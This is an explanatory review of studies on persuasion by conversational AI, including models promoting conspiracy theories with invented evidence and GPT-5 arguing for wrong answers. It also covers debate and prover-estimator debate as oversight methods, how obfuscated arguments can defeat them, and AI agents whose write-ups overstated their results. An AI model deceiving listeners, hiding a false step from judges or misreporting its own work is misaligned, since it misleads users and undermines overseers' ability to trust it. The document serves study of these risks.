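*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100, discussed it for two to ten turns with one of 19 AI models told to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points, based on a comparison of final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

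A conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. Reading 200 words by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and talking to it moved them 3.6 points more than that. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

The researchers also tried to make the models more persuasive by giving each model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the listener's moral values. The instruction to give plenty of facts and evidence worked best. Its average effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can".

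Training made AI systems up to 51% more persuasive. In the most successful method, a second model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change the listener's mind. The AI system then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to change the listener's mind most. According to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, this raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of the much larger GPT-4o. The method added only 0.6 points on average to commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively. Giving the models personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

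### More claims, more persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues think most of these gains have a common cause, which they call information density: the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. When they compared the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across everything they tested.

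The number of claims may not be the whole cause, because telling a model to give evidence also changes what kind of claims it makes and how it presents them. The strength of the relationship is also very uncertain, because there were only eight instructions to compare. But the result counts against the idea that listeners simply average the arguments they hear. They changed their views more when they heard more claims, as did the mock jurors who heard seven arguments instead of one.

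### What happened to accuracy

The researchers used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

Accuracy was lower where persuasion was higher. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to give facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Choosing the reply that would persuade most lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

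Hackenburg and colleagues then looked at the 500 conversations that combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training. These conversations moved people's views by 15.9 points. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation in the study contained 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

More persuasive models are not always less accurate. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate and no less persuasive.

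The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. However, conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. A model may make false claims because it runs out of true ones when it tries to produce 25 facts in nine minutes.

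### Whether the listeners had doubts

Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask participants whether they believed each claim, so these results don't show that people doubted many of the claims but were persuaded by an impressive overall case. Someone who heard seven false claims may have believed all of them.

Listeners who spotted the false claims could still have had good reason to change their minds. The most persuasive conversations contained roughly 16 accurate claims, more than three times as many as the average conversation. The case for a policy also often rests on several independent reasons, so it can still hold if a few of them are wrong.

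To find people who were persuaded despite their doubts, researchers would need to have participants rate each claim and the conclusion more than once. To test whether structure overcomes doubt, they could give one group the claims as an orderly argument and another group the same claims as loose remarks. Both versions would need to make it equally clear how the claims bear on the conclusion. If the orderly version then raised belief in the conclusion without raising belief in any of the claims, that would be good evidence that structure can overcome doubt.

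In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people talk with an AI system and asked them after every message from it how far they agreed with a proposition. About half of the participants barely changed their views. The rest changed their views a lot early on and then moved partly back towards their original views, which a single question at the end would not have shown.

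In another group, 76 people also rated several related beliefs before and after the conversation. For the proposition that social media are making people stupid, one such belief might be that feeds of short posts reduce attention span. Moore and colleagues used the ratings to test a computer simulation of listeners, and did not look for people who doubted the supporting claims but accepted the conclusion. They also chose the related beliefs beforehand, so their list might not include a claim that the AI system made up during the conversation.

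### Advisers who argue for wrong answers

Political questions seldom have a correct answer, so it is hard to say who was wrongly persuaded. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reported four experiments using questions that have correct answers. Most of the questions were about physics, probability or logic, and each had two possible answers. Participants answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, who argued for the answer the researchers had assigned.

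In the third experiment, the adviser was an AI model that argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or in none of them. The fifth question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The AI now argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many people switched to it:

| Feedback after each conversation | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
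|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Participants learned nothing | 38% | 48% |

Each percentage is the share of people who gave up a right answer for a wrong one, which Jones and colleagues describe as a measure of trust. A good record therefore made the AI more harmful when it was wrong, if people knew about the record. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

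Other participants saw only a short message stating which answer was correct, with no reasons. Of these, 17% switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. So people were responding to more than the AI system's recommendation.

People became warier with experience only if they found out the correct answers. In the first experiment, participants learned the answers, and the share persuaded by an AI that was always wrong fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. There was no such decline in the second experiment, where participants did not learn the answers. On a final question that participants had been unsure about, 89% sided with an AI that had been wrong four times and 90% with one that had been right four times.

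Yet participants in the second experiment had some idea that the AI that had been wrong was less reliable. When asked how often it had said incorrect things, they gave it 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.0 for the AI that had been right. They may have had doubts that they did not act on when choosing an answer. But they rated each adviser as a whole, after the last conversation, so we can't tell whether they doubted any particular step.

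### False statements and mathematics

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Over all five conversations, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a human. These figures include conversations in which the participant agreed with the adviser from the start. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed with the participant, GPT-5 won people over 78% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 63% when arguing for the wrong one. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one.

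Human advisers were clearly more persuasive when they argued for the truth. The difference may have been smaller for GPT-5, but the experiment was too small to establish this. When Jones and colleagues combined all four experiments, arguing for the truth gave AI advisers hardly any advantage with people who had been 50% confident in their own answer, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who had been 90% confident. Knowing something about a subject seems to protect people from being misled, but they usually ask for advice on subjects they know little about.

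An AI model also searched the conversations for false statements. It found at least one in 94% of conversations where an AI adviser argued for a wrong answer, and in 7% where the adviser argued for the right one. Advisers used mathematics, sound or faulty, in 39% of all conversations, including those with human advisers. AI advisers used it more often when arguing for the right answer.

GPT-5 sometimes made mathematical errors even when arguing for a true answer. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to that size. GPT-5 repeatedly got the scaled-down height of Mount Everest wrong, in one case giving about 0.15 mm instead of about 0.04 mm.

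In other cases, a wrong answer was hard to defend. If a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, it reaches half its final size on day nine. AI advisers assigned to argue for day five gave up in 54% of conversations. Checking the answer takes one doubling, which is much easier than checking a forecast about corrosion.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can make people's beliefs more accurate. In experiments published by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in 2024, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI model then gave them evidence against it. Their belief fell considerably, whereas earlier attempts to correct such beliefs usually had modest effects.

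Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, looked for the cause by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In the first of two experiments, participants began with an average belief of about 82 out of 100:

| What was different about the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the AI argued with evidence as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
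| The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| The AI tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the AI told more stories and used more metaphors, but these did not fully make up for it. The change removed both the facts and the reasoning, so it can't show whether participants judged the facts carefully or were impressed by their number.

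The short replies contained about a third fewer claims and worked at least as well. This does not necessarily contradict the results on information density. If each claim adds 0.3 points, removing eight or nine should reduce the effect by less than three points, and this experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points.

Most participants still believed the theory afterwards. In the standard version, 16.5% of those who had thought it more likely true than false came to think it more likely false.

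### Talking people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the method works in the other direction. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. The table covers three separate experiments, with changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100:

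| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them, but debunking produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion.

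The participants showed little sign of doubting the false evidence. Those who heard the case for a theory rated the AI's arguments at 4.11 out of 5, and those who heard the case against rated them at 3.84. Both groups thought the AI was about equally unbiased. Participants were rating whole conversations, so they could have doubted a few claims, but people who distrusted much of the evidence would probably not have given such high ratings.

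Telling the model to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote the theories by about two-thirds. This was partly because it didn't argue for the theory in 15% of these conversations, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect.

In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard model still raised belief by 11.5 points. It could do so because true claims can support a false conclusion if the speaker leaves out context. A listener who checked every claim in such a conversation might find nothing wrong. She would have to notice that the conclusion didn't follow from the claims. In the planted-error studies, most people failed to report a missing step.

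A fourth experiment tested more advanced models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 23, 21 and 16 points. Claude persuaded people the most but had the smallest share of false claims, at 41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

In this experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. The three models that raised belief made people only slightly more willing to share a post in favour of it, and none of these increases was statistically reliable. Participants may have kept some doubt that their ratings didn't reveal, or they may have believed the theory but feared looking foolish.

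The new beliefs were easy to reverse. In the first experiment, a second AI conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. Correction worked better here than in the warehouse fire experiment, where people kept using a claim they knew had been withdrawn. The AI's corrections came immediately and could replace a false explanation with a true one. For example, one participant who had come to believe in chemtrails learned that the trails behind aircraft are contrails.

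### The cost of checking

A model can produce another plausible claim in a second, but a listener may need several minutes to check it. If each check took three minutes, the 22.5 claims in the most persuasive political conversations would take more than an hour to check, while the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

The structure of an argument affects how many of its claims a person has to check. If an AI system gives the resident 22 separate reasons for a new bridge, she can check the three best and ignore the others, but she has to check every step of a series argument with 22 steps.

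Companies could make AI systems less accurate without intending to mislead anyone. The model that chose among replies in Hackenburg's experiments did so only by how much each would change the listener's opinion, and false claims became slightly more common. The larger fall in accuracy between the two versions of GPT-4o came from OpenAI's own training. OpenAI has not published the details, so we don't know whether the company rewarded anything like persuasion. Feedback from users might not correct the problem, since people gave higher ratings to the AI that promoted conspiracy theories.

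### Chatbots in everyday use

In nearly all of these trials, researchers paid people to discuss a topic with an AI system instructed to persuade them. There is little evidence from everyday use. The best comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of it. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

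After eight weeks, this had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary version of the chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

Timing may explain part of this gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. If it faded as quickly as the effects of talking to GPT-4o, about 0.14 would remain after a month, which is still four times the effect of the hidden persuasion.

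The chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mention the subject. When it did, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even so, people in this group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

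Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk. Their study covered one policy, and the participants knew they were in an experiment. The study also tested a chatbot that slips an opinion into conversations about other things, whereas a resident who asks a chatbot whether her town needs a new bridge has chosen the subject herself and will probably read the whole answer.

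## Tests of ways to help people find the flaw

A resident who asks a chatbot whether her town needs a new bridge could guard against a bad answer in several ways. She could imagine that the answer is wrong, write down why she accepts each step, or learn to diagram the argument. She could also have an opponent, an expert or a computer program look for the flaw. Researchers have tested all of these methods, though seldom on the same kind of argument.

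Telling the resident to be careful probably won't help. Simon and Read list many studies in which researchers warned people about a bias, explained the harm it does or paid them to avoid it, and conclude that biased reasoning generally continues anyway. One likely reason is that people don't notice their opinions shifting, so they can't correct for it. The mock jurors, for example, misremembered their own ratings.

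### Considering the opposite

*A Third View of the Black Box* (Simon, 2004) discusses trials in light of research in which mock jurors had to consider, shortly before their final decision, that the other side might be right. *It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015) reports that this cut coherence shifts by about half. But the shifts were not always large to begin with, which made any reduction hard to measure.

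Carbone tried to improve on this by starting earlier. In an experiment with 306 mock jurors, Carbone told some of them from the start to play devil's advocate. These jurors wrote down what might be wrong with each piece of evidence, for example that a fingerprint was only partial. They listed 7.4 problems on average.

The instruction did not bring participants who convicted and those who acquitted closer together. Participants rated the evidence from -7 (strongly implies innocence) to 7 (strongly implies guilt). After the verdict, the two groups' average ratings were 3.8 points apart with the instruction and 2.9 without it, though the wider gap could be due to chance. People who listed many problems were no less divided than people who listed few.

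The two instructions require different things, which may explain the different results. A juror who leans towards guilt and has to find fault with everything will also find fault with the alibi, and may end up more certain of guilt. If she has to suppose that the defendant is innocent, she must find another explanation for the same evidence. But Simon's instruction also came later in the task, and nobody has compared the two in a single experiment.

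If this explanation is right, the resident should spend less time looking for flaws in each of the consultant's steps. Instead, she should suppose that the old bridge will still be strong in ten years and ask what else could have produced the sensor readings. Wet winters and drifting sensors are both plausible explanations.

Carbone also told some jurors in advance that they would have to justify their verdict to a group of lawyers. Carbone predicted that this would make the shifts larger, because people who expect to defend a decision want to look sure of it. The warning had no detectable effect.

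### Writing down a reason

Having to give a reason for each separate decision did help in a more recent experiment, reported in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Students on a data science course at an American university spent 20 minutes writing a proposal for a data analysis, and then GPT-4.1 gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it.

Four of the suggestions were sound and four were deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Another drew an illogical conclusion from possible results of the analysis. A third recommended an irrelevant data source, and the fourth recommended an unsuitable structure for the proposal.

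The main comparison was between 65 students who accepted or rejected each suggestion and 64 who also had to write a short reason for every decision:

| Students' task | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Students who accepted all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on each suggestion | 81% | 65% | 31% |
| Decide on each suggestion and give a reason | 86% | 41% | 16% |

A third group could accept everything at once, as many commercial writing tools allow, and 32% did so. Making people decide item by item therefore did nothing by itself to stop them from accepting the whole list. Going item by item had worked better in the Sally Clark case, where people gave a probability each time, whereas the students could click "accept" eight times without estimating anything.

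The students' written reasons show that they often rejected a flawed suggestion without finding the flaw. Of the 64 students, 22 identified the faulty logic, but only 14 said that something was factually wrong with the theory or its references. The only reason 18 students gave for rejecting the theory was that it contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it. They made the right decision, but they might have accepted an invented theory that fit their argument.

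The illogical conclusion was easier to identify, probably because everything a student needed was on the screen. An invented theory can look real to anyone who doesn't know the subject or look it up. Writing a reason prompts people to use what they know, and Tao and colleagues worry that it will mainly help students who already know a lot.

Some students wrote very little. One gave "Extra evidence always nice" as a reason for accepting the fictitious references, and others copied the same few words into several boxes. Tao and colleagues suggest giving students specific questions about what to check. This fits the result for AI checkers, which found far more missing steps when their instructions defined the kinds of error to look for.

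The extra time may have helped as much as the writing. Among students who did not accept everything, those who gave reasons typically took about five minutes, compared with two minutes for those who didn't. Being asked for a reason may also have made them suspicious, but general suspicion should have led them to reject more of the sound suggestions too, and they did not.

Half of the suggestions were flawed, which is far more than a student would normally get from GPT-4.1 or a newer model. Someone who writes fifty reasons and finds one mistake may soon stop trying. It would be more practical for the resident to write a reason only for the steps the conclusion depends on. For step 3, she might write "because corrosion has been speeding up", and then notice that this is a fact about the past.

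### Learning to map an argument

An argument map is a diagram with the conclusion at the top and lines that connect each claim to what it supports. If the resident drew one for the consultant's paper, she would see that the forecast of the bridge's strength depends entirely on the three claims below it, and she would be less likely to mistake the five steps for five separate reasons.

*Improving Analytical Reasoning and Argument Understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) tested a 12-week university seminar in which students used software to map arguments from philosophy papers. The students took the logical reasoning section of the American law school admission test before and after the course. Their scores improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group's. A gain that large would lift an average student above roughly three quarters of the comparison group.

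The students were not randomly assigned to the seminar, so they may have been unusually keen to improve. They also got weekly practice and individual feedback, either of which could have helped without the diagrams. The test seems to suit the problem of missing steps, because many of its questions ask for an unstated assumption or a flaw in a short passage. But people taking the test know there is something to find, unlike readers of a consultant's paper.

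An argument map shows how claims fit together, so it should help people judge whether an argument is valid more than whether its claims are true. For example, a student could draw a perfect map of an argument that depends on an invented theory.

### Hearing an opponent

In a debate, each side has a reason to look for the flaw in the other's argument. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debates to train AI systems. Two systems argue for different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person who knows less than either of them decides which has won. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly.

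The method could save the judge a lot of checking, even for a long series argument. Suppose the rival engineer claims that the bridge's sensors have drifted. The consultant produces a certificate showing that a technician recalibrated them in March, and the rival replies that the certificate belongs to sensors on another bridge. If the rival has picked the step that matters, the resident only has to compare two serial numbers and doesn't have to understand corrosion.

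Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested this with people, including 12 members of a university debating team, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The questions were about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two debaters who had the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. They could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

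Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates. They were right in 74% of another 96 sessions, in which they talked to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, the judge was convinced 40% of the time. The debates were about a third shorter than these sessions.

Michael and colleagues then looked for the causes of the judges' mistakes. There were only about 25 wrong decisions in each setting, and a single decision could have several causes:

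| Cause of the mistake | Debates | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side did not use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest side exploited a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | None | 52% |

The last row shows the main advantage of having an opponent. A dishonest adviser working alone can leave out the passage that would settle the question, but an opponent has every reason to quote it. The second row, however, shows that pointing out a flaw is sometimes not enough. When the judges were at least 95% confident after a debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

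Judges who stop after one round have heard each side's opening statement but no replies. Michael and colleagues think a rule could fix this by requiring judges to wait for another round after the first one and whenever they change their minds. The resident could apply the same rule to herself. If the consultant's latest argument changes her mind, she would hear the rival's answer to it before deciding.

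The same study also used GPT-4 in place of the human experts. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% with a single adviser, so adding an opponent made no clear difference. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued alone for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because later models, such as GPT-5 in the trial by Jones and colleagues, are much better at defending wrong answers, which leaves an opponent more to correct.

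Whether an opponent helps people find the flaw depends on how the debate works. The two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested helped people no more than a reasoning trace did, but neither argument replied to the other, and readers couldn't ask questions. The hard science problems also had no equivalent of a genuine quotation from a story, which a judge could trust without understanding the rest.

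Michael and colleagues' judges had no opinion about the stories beforehand, either. A resident who has spent years campaigning for a new bridge may interpret each reply in her side's favor, and the rival engineer's best argument may just annoy her.

### When neither side can find the false step

Debate can fail even with a careful judge and an honest expert. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know that some step is false but neither can feasibly work out which one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that the problem arose naturally in earlier experiments, so it can occur without anyone planning it.

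Their example uses prime numbers, which no smaller number except 1 divides exactly. It is easiest to see with a small number first. Suppose a debater claims that 8,051 is prime, and supports this with three steps:

1. No number from 2 to 29 divides it.
2. No number from 30 to 59 divides it.
3. No number from 60 to 89 divides it.

The debater can stop at 89 because any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90. The third step is false, since 8,051 is 83 × 97, and an opponent with a calculator can soon find the mistake.

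Now suppose the number has hundreds of digits and is the product of two large primes. The Miller-Rabin test can quickly show that the number is not prime without revealing what divides it. Finding the factors is much harder, and the security of RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on that difficulty. Both debaters can therefore know that one of the claims about ranges is false without knowing which.

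If the opponent guesses a range, the debater can split it into smaller ones and repeat the claim for each. With ten ranges in every round, the opponent has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly six times in a row. So even though the opponent is right about the conclusion, they will almost certainly lose if the rules require them to point to the false step.

An opponent who knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false, but not which one, can be 90% sure of each claim and still be certain that they are not all true. A judge who treats every probable claim as true would accept a conclusion that both debaters know is false.

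Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. They call the debater who defends an answer the prover and the opponent the estimator. A debate then goes like this:

1. The prover breaks the question into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for these claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover chooses one claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
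4. They repeat the process with that claim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

The prover gains points when the estimator's figures disagree with the next round's figures, or with the person's judgment at the end, but only if she correctly said which way the estimator was wrong.

In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% probability and also say that they cannot all be true. The prover doesn't know which claim is false, so she usually chooses a true one, and the estimator is wrong about that claim by only ten percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error is at most one percentage point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

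### What the repair assumes

The main assumption, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability, is that small errors about the smaller claims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. In one of their examples, the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two thirds of them do. If each favourable study has a 5% chance of turning out to be wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being overturned, however many studies there are.

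A series argument, in which every step is necessary, becomes less stable with each added step. If each of twenty steps has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 100%. So an honest prover whose only argument is a long, delicate series may lose even if every step is true.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the estimator can't distinguish such a chain from an obfuscated argument. They also think people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend very precisely on many imprecise claims. The stability assumption is needed only for true arguments to win, so an honest estimator can still keep a false argument from winning when the assumption fails.

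For a true argument to win, the prover must also have the correct answer to every smaller claim, which it may not if the question is at the edge of its ability. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on this extra power, but the limit rises more than eightfold with each additional claim in a round, so each round can contain only a few claims.

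Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee is also about averages. They show that, over many debates, the rewards would favour AI systems that answer correctly. That could be useful for training, but a judge, such as a resident deciding one dispute about a bridge, couldn't use it to tell who is right. They recommend experiments with language models but don't report any, and they list systematic mistakes by the human judges as a problem for later work.

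An earlier version of their own proof had an error in the main theorem that took time to find. It came from defining stability by how likely one claim is given others. Three of the authors found the error and corrected it by using the probability of each claim on its own. The overall result still holds, but under a different condition from the one that readers of the first version had accepted.

### Asking an expert

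An expert may notice an invented theory or an unlikely number that other readers would miss. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes a demanding test with expert judges. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the questions' original authors judged the results and rejected both.

Two cases are too few to show how often experts catch mistakes. The original authors had also thought about these questions before the agents started. Most reviewers know less about the problem they are reviewing and have only a few hours to learn about it.

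Having something to measure the result against helps even more. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. According to its October 2026 report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the human method.

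Epoch AI could compare the write-ups with what the methods achieved. An expert with only the write-up could only have judged whether the reasoning sounded right, and might have been misled by the same things that mislead other readers. For the bridge, a diver who measures the steel could therefore be more useful than a professor who rereads the consultant's paper.

### Checking every step by computer

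Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language, in which every line must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and have a program check every line. The program checks the end of a long proof as strictly as the beginning, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. In their acknowledgements, Brown-Cohen and colleagues thank one such program, Lean, for not accepting the second author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of their proof.

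The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that gives a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, but most were minor and none overturned the theorem.

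People who trusted the theorem before then were therefore right about it, even though parts of the published proof were wrong. They could hardly have believed that every page was correct. If each page independently had a 99.9% chance of being free of errors, the chance that all 15,000 were error-free would be about one in three million.

Their trust could still be reasonable, because a mistake in the argument for a step doesn't make the step false. Mathematicians can often repair a proof by adding a missing case or proving the step another way. Whether to trust the theorem depended on the chance that the proof contained an error nobody could repair, which may be far smaller than the chance that it contained any error. Someone who multiplied the figures for the pages would have rejected a true theorem.

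This is a favourable case, though, because other mathematicians had relied on the theorem in their own work, so they had chances to notice if something was badly wrong. A paper that one consultant wrote last month has no such history, so finding an error in it should worry the resident more. She also can't assume the error can be fixed. If the forecast in step 3 is wrong, there may be no other way to reach the conclusion.

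Most arguments can't be checked in this way because a program can only confirm that a conclusion follows from its starting assumptions. In mathematics, people agree on a small set of assumptions, but the consultant's are claims about sensors, weather and prices that someone has to investigate. The forecast also doesn't strictly follow from past readings.

Translating an ordinary argument into a formal language is also difficult. The consultant would have to define "replace", "cost" and "the legal limit" exactly, and readers would then have to check that the formal version meant the same as the paper. If the translation were flawed, they could end up with a valid proof of a different claim.

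Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for the rest. For the bridge, a program could check the calculation that turns a given rate of corrosion into a loss of strength. If someone tried to formalise the whole argument, the program would also reject the conclusion until they ruled out closing the bridge. It would then accept the argument, including the claim about wet winters.
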